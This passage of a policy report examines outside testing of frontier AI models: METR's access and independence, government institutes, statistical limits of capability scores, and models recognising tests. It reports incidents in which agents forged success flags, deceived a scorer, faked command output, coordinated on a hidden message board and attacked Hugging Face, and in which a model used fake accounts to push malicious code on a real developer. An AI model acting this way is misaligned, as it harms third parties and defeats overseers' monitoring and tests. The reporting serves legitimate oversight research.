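Companies that cannot buy the chips can rent computing power over the internet from cloud companies, which Tang and Tran call a path of least resistance. The House has passed a Remote Access Security Act to bring such rentals under export law. One proposal would make cloud companies scrutinise any customer whose use exceeds some threshold, but a customer can divide a large job among several accounts or providers. If it can split the work ten ways, the threshold has to be about ten times lower to catch it. Cloud companies would then have to watch many more ordinary customers, such as university researchers and startups, and compare activity across accounts to see which ones belonged together. Some members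 of the working group thought this problem manageable, because training a leading model takes far more computing power than almost anything else people do in the cloud.

Chinese officials already distrust American chips, and Tang and Tran argue that closer monitoring, such as chips that report their location or licences that require a list of users, gives them another reason to prefer Chinese chips. If China stops buying American chips, the United States can no longer attach conditions to their sale.

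## Frontier models: outside testers, their access and their independence

Exporters of AI chips to China must have the chips tested by a laboratory, though they can choose which one. Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, have mostly been free to skip outside testing. When they allow it, the tester usually works by invitation and on terms the developer has agreed to.

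The best-known private tester is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in California. The government testers include Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists two more private evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic still picks its own evaluators, as factories in Gujarat once picked their auditors.

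### The terms of METR's work

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 assessments of AI models between March 2023 and September 2026. METR carried out 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models that anyone can download, from DeepSeek and, in one case, also Qwen. A tester can examine such a model without an invitation and cannot lose access to it, but must wait for its release.

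METR can start testing earlier when it partners with a developer. It had access to GPT-5 for about four weeks before OpenAI released the model in August 2025, though OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. The terms of these partnerships have varied a good deal since then.

| METR's work in 2026 | What it saw | The company's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March | Information about AI agents used inside the companies | Could read a draft in advance, but had no right to approve it |
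| Investigation at OpenAI, August | About 1,300 records of agents at work, and conversations with staff | Could redact |
| Review of Anthropic's case on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could redact or veto |
| Assessment of automated research at Anthropic, November | The internal risk report and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

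Anthropic did not use its powers over the October review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company redacted nothing and that its comments led only to minor changes. But even an unused veto matters, because the reviewers know about it while they write and the public might never hear of a review that the company had blocked.

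On 15 October Anthropic announced better terms. Six METR employees now work in its offices with company equipment and roughly the access an employee has. The company cannot veto their conclusions, Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can still make them redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

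That remaining power can be large. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared three weeks after the announcement, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, which is more than most governments knew about their preshipment inspectors. Readers still cannot check the reasoning, and METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

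The spring pilot gave companies less control over the text, but METR explains in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that participants could leave quietly and that its relationships with them shaped the process. A company expecting bad news could have withdrawn this way, much as a chip exporter can go to a second laboratory after a failed test. All four companies appear in the published report.

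### Free access instead of a fee

METR does not accept payment for these assessments. It is funded by donations and was seeking about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026 (METR, 2025). It does accept free access to models and free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for model use. The investigators at OpenAI estimated that they had used about $400,000 worth of tokens at OpenAI's expense.

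The tokens probably matter less than the access, since a donor could replace the tokens but only OpenAI can give METR access to OpenAI. In the condition for honest reporting, q × L > B, the tester's gain from leniency (B) is therefore the next invitation rather than a fee. METR also has few other developers to work with. Its website lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners.

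Under Anthropic's own criteria, an independent evaluator cannot hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial criterion more easily than the operational one, because its team relies on Anthropic for computers, office space and access to unreleased models, though not for salaries.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it gives METR, and METR has personal ties to the company that would disqualify an accountant from auditing it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of these employees.

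The objection about authority is hard to answer. The objection about personal ties is reasonable too, but METR's conduct suggests that those ties have not made it reluctant to criticise. In May METR (2026) reported that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In October it criticised the August report more broadly. Anthropic has so far responded to a year of such reviews by giving METR more access.

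But METR has never had to tell Anthropic that a model was too dangerous to release. In 2025, and in both of its reviews of the August 2026 report, it criticised some of the arguments but agreed that the risk was low. A company can tolerate that kind of criticism, so a finding of high risk in the week before a major release would be a much better test of whether METR is independent enough to be honest.

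### What METR made of Anthropic's case

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developer did not intend. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low. The argument comes down to three claims: the models probably lack strong abilities to do harm undetected; they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects everything they do and that Anthropic has failed to notice; and if they did have such misalignment, monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop much of the harm.

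Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this case for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly for the first reason. They put much less weight on the company's safeguards and its training of the models to behave well. They judged the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with any confidence, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If a method is likely to find low risk even when the risk is high, that finding is very weak evidence that the risk is low.

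Why does it matter which reason someone accepts, if the conclusion is the same? Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a model is severely misaligned, a 1 percent chance that a misaligned model would be able to cause a catastrophe, and a 40 percent chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. These figures are invented. The risk is

0.05 × 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.0002, or 0.02 percent

If the next model is far more capable and the second figure rises to 50 percent, the risk becomes 1 percent, which is fifty times as high, even though the training and safeguards are no worse. An agreement based on a model's limited ability holds only for models of about that ability, and developers are working hard to make the next one more capable.

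Anthropic gave the reviewers its internal report, including examples it had left out of the public one. Those examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outside review was most useful here, because someone with only the public report would have been too reassured about one of the main safeguards and would have had no way to know that.

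The reviewers saw only that report, and they call their work relatively lightweight. They had more access a year earlier for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), when Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and other internal material, and METR interviewed Anthropic's staff. A reviewer who reads only what the company has written can find a weak argument but will probably miss an omission, a problem TÜV Rheinland also had with PIP's design file.

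Omissions occur even when nobody intends them. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did), Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling material for METR in August noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

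Anthropic, not METR, found the fourth incident, and it did so because an outsider was about to look. An outside review based on a finished report is less likely to prompt such a discovery, because the company does not have to reopen its files.

### After the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed-off environment, but many of them joined in an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate. They spent six days on its premises, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces the opening of their report. OpenAI had planned on two days but invited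 them back twice.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2026) describes how one agent concluded that it could not solve its exercise legitimately and, on 8 July, set up a message board in a shared file store. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting there. They soon worked out how to forge the "flag" that proved success in any exercise.

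Agents that had read a paper about ExploitGym wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail anyone who had obviously cheated, so they spent days trying to deceive it instead of submitting the forged flags and stopping. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason for joining was to learn how the scorer worked.

The investigators also looked for attempts to hide the cheating. In more than 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent faked a command's output so that it appeared to run one thing while running another, although the fakes the investigators saw were obvious trials. Agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than the scorer.

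A test before release would have had trouble showing any of this. The main model was internal, so a pre-release testing rule would not have applied to it. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity, and METR's list dates its assessment of that model to 26 June, less than two weeks before the agents set up their board. A tester that runs one agent at a time cannot learn what 1,200 agents will do once they can exchange messages. The investigators also learned the agents' motives because they could read the agents' raw written reasoning.

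OpenAI's agreement with them was narrow. They could study the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in connection with the attack, and nearly all their data came from the week of 7 to 13 July. They could not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in had gone, or whether its planned remedies were adequate. OpenAI has since said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July. The agreement did not cover whether OpenAI should have noticed the message boards in May, which its customers might want an outsider to assess.

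The investigators could not rerun the main model under slightly different conditions because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They had so many transcripts and so little time that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 models to read them. One of these models described an agent's misleading code submission without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators found no sign that the model had deliberately played this down. But GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, so a model from another developer would have been a safer choice.

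OpenAI decided who investigated, for how long, on which questions, and what to do about the findings. It wrote its own report, drawing partly on the investigators' report, but did not show it to them before publication, and their remit did not include checking its claims. The investigation gives good evidence of what the agents did in that week and much weaker evidence that OpenAI has fixed the problem.

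METR wants such investigations to become routine. According to The Decoder, METR would like companies to log incidents systematically and look for the causes of the worst ones, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. A standing agreement would also keep a company from setting the scope after it knows what went wrong.

### Government testers

The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and taxpayers fund it, so no developer can take away its income. But ministers set it up as a research body rather than a regulator, without the power to block a release or demand an unreleased model, so it too has depended on developers for access.

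The institute's independence showed in a test of Claude Mythos 5 that went wrong in July 2026. The model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer, who had nothing to do with the test, to approve malicious code. The institute published an account of the incident, which embarrassed both itself and Anthropic. The two agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed in public about why newer models had behaved better. The newer models might have been better trained or better at recognising a test. Buyers of those models would want to know which, and a tester that needed Anthropic's money might have been slower to disagree publicly.

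A government may also want AI companies to do well. In February 2025 the British government changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" and on the same day announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The government that runs the institute may therefore be a customer of a company whose models the institute tests, though this does not show that any minister has softened a finding.

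The conflict is sharper in the United States. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models before and after release. The department renamed it in June 2025 and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

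The Commerce Department also contains the Bureau of Industry and Security, whose head reportedly pressed his staff to approve H200 exports faster. The department promotes American AI abroad, so it has little reason to welcome bad news about an American model. It has no such reason to soften criticism of Chinese models, such as the unfavourable evaluation of DeepSeek's models that CAISI published in September 2025. That evaluation may well have been accurate, but a critical report on a leading American model, published before the model's release, would be stronger evidence of CAISI's independence.

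So a government tester doesn't depend on developers for money, but its reports may not lead to action. The government has more power to act on them than METR could have, but it may prefer not to, like a finance ministry that ignored its inspectors' reports.

Using both kinds of tester would help, because METR does not answer to a minister and AISI does not rely on donations. But they are not entirely separate. METR is working with AISI, belongs to a consortium run by CAISI's parent agency, and gives technical help to the European AI Office. These ties probably make all of them better at testing, but they also make agreement between METR and AISI about a model weaker evidence than a blind back-check.

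### Security, secrets and speed

Companies have real reasons to limit what outsiders see. Anthropic says in its announcement that some information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It said the redactions in METR's November assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding that information protects Anthropic's business, but there could also be a safety argument for it, since a faster race would leave everyone less time for testing.

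The company decides what to redact, and the same paragraph can contain both dangerous information and facts that embarrass the company. METR's right to disclose that redactions were made, and whether its conclusions depended on them, is a sensible partial remedy. A stronger remedy would let a second outsider, perhaps a government institute, read the redacted passages and state publicly whether the secrecy was justified.

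Testing can also cause harm. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave them access to the open internet. As is normal in such tests, they also lacked the anti-hacking safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models. A developer may therefore hesitate to give an outside laboratory a model without safeguards out of concern for safety rather than a wish to hide something.

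Each additional tester increases the risk of a leak. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. For unreleased models, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to the model by a codename. These precautions are reasonable, but they make it hard for anyone else to know that a test took place if the results are never published.

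Having the tester work in the company's offices addresses much of this. The secrets stay on the company's equipment, and the tester can read far more than a developer would send out. A resident team also saves time because it already knows how the company's systems work. A developer racing its competitors does not want to wait while outsiders learn them.

The drawback is that people who share an office for years tend to start treating each other as colleagues. Rotating the staff would reduce that risk but lose some of their knowledge. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests would be especially useful with rotating staff, because a new team could rerun the old team's tests and see whether it got the same results.

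### Who can stop a release?

METR cannot stop a release, and the two government institutes began without that power. Their findings may persuade a developer or alarm its customers, but the developer decides whether to release the model.

In May, for example, METR judged Anthropic's argument about automated research inadequate, which led to a revised argument. METR updated its review to cover the changes it expected to see in the public report. This was worth doing, but it corrected only the document.

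METR reviewed part of the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic wrote that threshold, lists an update to it in the August report, and judges whether its own models have crossed it. METR published its doubts on 5 November, almost four months after 15 July, so they could hardly have affected what Anthropic did with those models in July.

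*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic. One is that the third version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities, dropped its commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. He also points out that the company delayed its Mythos model, even though the delay hurt the company. Developers do sometimes hold back a model, but an outside tester cannot enforce a promise that the company can drop when it becomes inconvenient.

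In September Amodei compared resident evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank cannot ask its supervisor to leave. The comparison would be closer if a developer agreed by contract, before anyone knew the results, not to release a model until the evaluator had published its report. The developer could still release a model that the evaluator thought unsafe, but its customers, insurers and government would be able to read the report first.

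Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can request an outside review of the risk report. The Trust could be a better client than Anthropic's managers because, if it chose the tester, the people whose work the tester judged would not decide whether to invite it back. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not asked for a review of the August report.

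## Frontier models: how accurately capabilities can be measured before release

Even if a developer gave an honest, well-funded tester everything it asked for and waited for the report, the tester could not certify a frontier model the way a laboratory certifies the speed of a chip. The tester could prove that the model can do something by watching it do so. But the reliability of a certificate that the model cannot do something would depend on the tester's effort, the number of tasks and the model's behaviour during the test.

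### Why a score is a lower bound

A model's score depends on how the tester prompts and equips it and on how many attempts it gets. Users may later find better prompts or tools, or try more often, so the score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

The effect of extra attempts is easy to measure. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the model's results on SRE-Bench, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing models). The model solved 88.0 percent of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2 percent within four. The share it failed fell from 12 percent to 0.8 percent with no change to the model or the tasks.

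Extra attempts make the most difference on tasks that a model rarely completes. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success follows the same formula as the chance of finding a faulty chip in a sample. A model that succeeds one time in twenty has about a 60 percent chance of failing ten attempts in a row, and a careful tester might then report that it cannot do the task. A user who makes a hundred attempts has a 99.4 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

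A model's test results also depend on its tools. Testers usually run a model inside a scaffold, which is software that lets it browse the web, edit files and keep track of a long task. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, reports in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that it runs each model in the strongest industry scaffold for its family. This keeps the test close to how people use the model, at least until someone publishes a better scaffold.

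A user can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data. Some developers of protein models, which biologists use to study and design proteins, leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 UK AISI found this filtering effective but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. Developers cannot prevent fine-tuning if anyone can download the model, so test results that were accurate on the day of release may not apply to a version that someone has since changed.

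Evaluators also make plain mistakes. In the July test in which Claude Mythos 5 targeted a real software developer, AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly and they had no apparent solution, as Cyber Daily reported. Failure on such a task reveals nothing about a model's ability, but it looks like any other failure in a table of results.

AI models make this kind of mistake too when they run the tests. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra allowed them so few tokens that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities.

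Some errors make a model look more capable than it is, so a score is a lower bound on capability only if the successes are real. The model may have been trained on the test material. OpenAI built new cybersecurity benchmarks because exposure to old vulnerabilities might have affected results. A model can also produce work that only looks correct. The Center for AI Safety describes a fake 3D image from GPT-5.5 that a grader could detect only by opening the project and inspecting the geometry.

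### Eight tasks out of twenty

Even perfect elicitation would leave the ordinary problem of small samples. Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards for any model that can solve more than 50 percent of a certain class of hacking tasks. A tester picks 20 such tasks at random, and the model solves 8. Its score is 40 percent, but a different 20 tasks might have given a different score. A standard formula for the 95 percent interval, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

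(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the score, n is the number of tasks and z is 1.96. For 8 out of 20 it gives a range of about 22 to 61 percent, so the test cannot show which side of the threshold the model is on.

| Tasks solved | Score | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 | 40% | 22% to 61% |
| 20 of 50 | 40% | 28% to 54% |
| 40 of 100 | 40% | 31% to 50% |
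| 80 of 200 | 40% | 33% to 47% |

With 100 tasks, the upper end is 49.8 percent, just under the threshold. Chip laboratories can test a few hundred chips fairly easily, but a hard hacking task may take an expert days to write, and someone has to check the model's answer.

The interval also assumes that the tasks are independent. If the 20 tasks were five puzzles in four slightly different versions each, the model might solve every version of two puzzles and none of the other three. The test would then give little more information than a score of 2 out of 5, for which the interval runs from 12 to 77 percent.

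Sampling error can raise or lower a score, but weak elicitation only lowers it. If a better scaffold turned three of the model's twelve failures into successes, its score would rise to 55 percent, above the threshold. The confidence interval doesn't account for this possibility because its formula doesn't include how hard the tester tried to elicit the capability.

### Tied on an index, 17 points apart at work

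Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compared them and four other models on work that Epoch's own staff do. Epoch graded the results by hand, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

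The design dates from a first round in October, in which Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five categories (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks included designing graphics and planning research projects. For each task, graders used a list of what they would expect from a human employee, and the score is the share of the list that the model's work achieved. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. In November none of the six models scored 100 percent on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

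In the October round, the two companies' previous models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, tied at 65 percent. If the two rounds were equally hard, Anthropic's newer model did much better on this measure and OpenAI's did no better. But Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, so the rounds may not have been equally hard.

Chance could account for part of the 17-point gap. Suppose the gap between the two models typically varied by 20 points from one task to the next, a figure invented for illustration. An average over 11 tasks would then have a margin of error of about 13 points, and the true gap could be anywhere from 4 to 30 points. So Fable 5.2 was probably better at this work, but the size of its lead is very uncertain.

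Another comparison that month had the opposite result. SemiAnalysis, which studies the chip and AI industries, has a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and cybersecurity. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. If they spread the tasks evenly, each field had about 19, so a result for one field is about as uncertain as the 8 out of 20 above.

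Epoch and SemiAnalysis could both be right, because they tested models on different tasks. Epoch's overall index score also hides differences between kinds of task. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, while Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall but 167 in software engineering. Epoch's newsletter of 23 October gave Fable 5.1 an overall score of 166, presumably because Epoch recalculates the index as new results come in. This two-point revision was as large as the overall lead Lee had reported for GPT-6 Astra.

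A general score is therefore a poor basis for a certificate. A regulator worried about hacking needs results from hacking tasks that somebody has checked. Such tasks can be hard to find. In its October reviews of other groups' benchmarks, Epoch judged one sound and three flawed, and had too little information to judge four more.

Grading can also introduce error. Epoch's staff graded the work themselves, which is slow, and many testers use an AI model instead. According to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI found that its automated grader agreed with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by humans, which could bias their grading.

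A low mark for quality does not show that a model is safe. Epoch would reject or revise a report that met 65 percent of its requirements, but a person can correct such a report and use it, just as a criminal can fix and use a half-working program. Tests of a model working alone don't measure what it can do with a competent person's help, which is how many people would use it.

### When institutes test the same model

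National AI institutes have tried something like the proficiency tests that blood laboratories take. In November 2024, the American and British institutes published a joint report on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which both had tested before its release. The model solved roughly a third of the challenges in each institute's hacking tests. But the American institute found it slightly worse than the best earlier model in its comparison, while the British institute found it better.

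The two institutes tested the same model on different challenges. The American institute used a public set, while the British one mixed public and private challenges and reported results by level of difficulty. Their similar scores were therefore partly a coincidence, and their different rankings do not show that either made a mistake.

An exercise the same month came closer to a proficiency test. Specialists from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, on general knowledge, several languages and its tendency to make things up. They reported that small differences in method and the techniques engineers use to make a model run more efficiently could both affect the results. Later exercises in 2025 covered AI agents and more languages.

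Those models are long out of date, but the reasons for disagreement still apply. Two institutes that want comparable results have to agree on the prompts, the scaffold, the number of attempts, the grading rules and the exact model version, because a difference in any of them can change the score.

They would also have to read the results differently. Suppose four institutes give a model the same hacking tasks and get scores of 35, 38, 40 and 60 percent. If these were measurements of lead in blood, the organiser would suspect the laboratory that reported 60. With an AI model, the institute that got 60 may have been the best at elicitation, and the other three may have missed much of what the model can do. Averaging the four scores would obscure the most useful one. The sensible next step is to check that the extra successes were real, then have the other institutes repeat the test with the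 top-scoring institute's tools.

A proficiency test also has a reference value that the organiser trusts. Nobody knows a frontier model's full ability, so joint tests can show which institute elicits the most of it, but not how much they all miss.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a pump or a chip, a frontier model may detect that it is being tested. It might then behave better in a test of conduct than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately underperform in a test of capability. The recent evidence from Britain almost all concerns conduct, though it came from a capability test that went wrong.

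UK AISI deliberately tests capabilities under permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off, according to its *Incident Report*. These conditions help reveal what a model can do, but they also make testing risky. From 25 to 28 July 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 of 122 attempts at two hacking challenges, according to AISI's technical report, as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of these, in 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it described the real developer it was attacking as a simulated character in the exercise, whereas testers usually worry that a model will recognise a test.

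In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, AISI's own analysis, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet access. They took the model's summary of its earlier work, added evidence that the developer was a real person, and then either let the model continue or asked it questions. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when they let it continue, it attacked in every run, even after 16 additions. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

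Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where their answers to questions indicated that an attack would harm real people. Such answers are therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave, and a tester who wants to know has to watch it work.

To find out how common such behaviour was, AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. When a model held back, AISI could see why by reading the model's written reasoning.

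| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
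| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work. GPT-5.5 might well attack in an easier setting, but a tester who could count only actions would have given both models the same result. The 8 percent figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because that model often ran out of room for more text before the exercise ended.

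The figures are even harder to interpret because models sometimes suspect that the exercise is a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2 percent of its runs, while the newer Claude models considered it much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not attribute the improvement to better training, and the zero for Opus 5.5 may make the model look better than it is.

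The figure for GPT-6 Astra may make the model look worse than it is. In 89 percent of its runs, it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10 percent for the others. A model that believes nobody is at risk may do things it would not do to a real person. AISI found this so hard to interpret that it left GPT-6 Astra out of its replays of the July incident.

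AISI still recommends treating a model's bad conduct as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. This seems right, because some models also say this in ordinary use, and in July Mythos 5 said it about a real person.

Tests can be made more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reported in April that models could not reliably tell its test runs from records of real use. But that was before GPT-6 Astra, and simulation awareness has risen with each of OpenAI's last three models in the AISI study. Hacking exercises are especially difficult because even a genuine one is partly artificial, so suspecting a simulation is often reasonable.

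All this depends on the models' written reasoning, which may not accurately reflect why they act. AISI had the full reasoning for all eight models, and a tester with less access would know less about why a model acted as it did. The study contains no evidence that any model hid an ability. If one did, its score would be too low for another reason, and the tester might never find out. Blood laboratories did their best work on samples they recognised as tests, but a model has no similarly obvious reason to do so.

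### "Can" and "cannot"

One verified success is enough to prove that a model can do a task, but repeated failure never proves that it cannot. If a model fails n independent attempts, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence only that its success rate is below about 3/n. The upper limit is about 26 percent after ten failures (the approximation is rough for small n) and 1 percent after 300. These limits apply only to the prompts and tools the tester used.

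Tests can therefore support, but not prove, METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic about the risk of catastrophe, which is that the models' abilities are limited.

There is still a good case for testing before release. Regulators mostly want to know about dangerous abilities, and a test can prove that a model has one. A developer that has watched its model break into a simulated network cannot reasonably argue that the model is harmless. Tests are much better at showing that safeguards are necessary than at showing they are unnecessary, which is a useful bias when a mistake could do serious harm.

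Repeated tests can also show a trend even when every score is too low, as long as they underestimate the models by about the same amount each time. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90 percent of runs at its base difficulty, a change large enough to see without exact measurement. They also report that the best downloadable models score about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models did six or seven months earlier. So if a top closed model gets a dangerous result, anyone may be able to download a similar model about half a year later.

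A wide safety margin can compensate for much of the remaining error. In the earlier example, the regulator was worried about models that could solve more than half of a class of hacking tasks. Suppose experience suggests that users' better tools will add up to 20 percentage points to a score after release. The tester would then want the upper end of the interval to be below 30 percent. With 20 tasks, a model would pass only if it solved no more than one, since the interval for 2 out of 20 reaches just over 30 percent. This rule would fail some harmless models, and developers would have some reason to complain, but it would rarely pass a dangerous one unless the 20-point allowance was too small.

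A margin is useful only while models are well below the threshold, and many no longer are. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests hacking. A perfect score is only a lower bound on a model's ability, because the test has no harder tasks. Testers can write harder ones, but they can no longer certify that a model like this lacks serious hacking ability. They can only help check whether the developer's safeguards keep people from using that ability.

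A certificate could still be useful for abilities that a model has not yet shown, but it would have to describe the test precisely, including the exact model version, the tools, the time and tokens allowed, the number of attempts and the date. A buyer who saw, for example, that the testers had made 300 attempts with the best scaffold available in November would know to ask for a new test when a better scaffold came out in March.

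## Accrediting AI assessors: European and American schemes

The reliability of even a precise certificate depends on the organisation that issues it. Governments have begun to write rules for who may assess AI companies, but by December 2026 few of those rules covered measuring what a model can do. Illinois was the first American state to require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor, and the audits start in 2028. California has passed two laws about AI auditors without requiring anyone to use one. The European Union requires outside certification for some AI products, but not for general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra.

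### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and most of the Act's product rules apply to "high-risk" systems. If AI is a safety component of a product that already needs outside approval, such as a medical device, the AI goes through that product's usual procedure. The maker of an AI-controlled insulin pump would join the queue for the same notified bodies that certify other devices.

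The Act also lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. For nearly all of them, the provider assesses its own system and signs its own declaration. But a provider of biometric systems, such as face recognition, must use a notified body unless it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are technical standards the EU has formally recognised.

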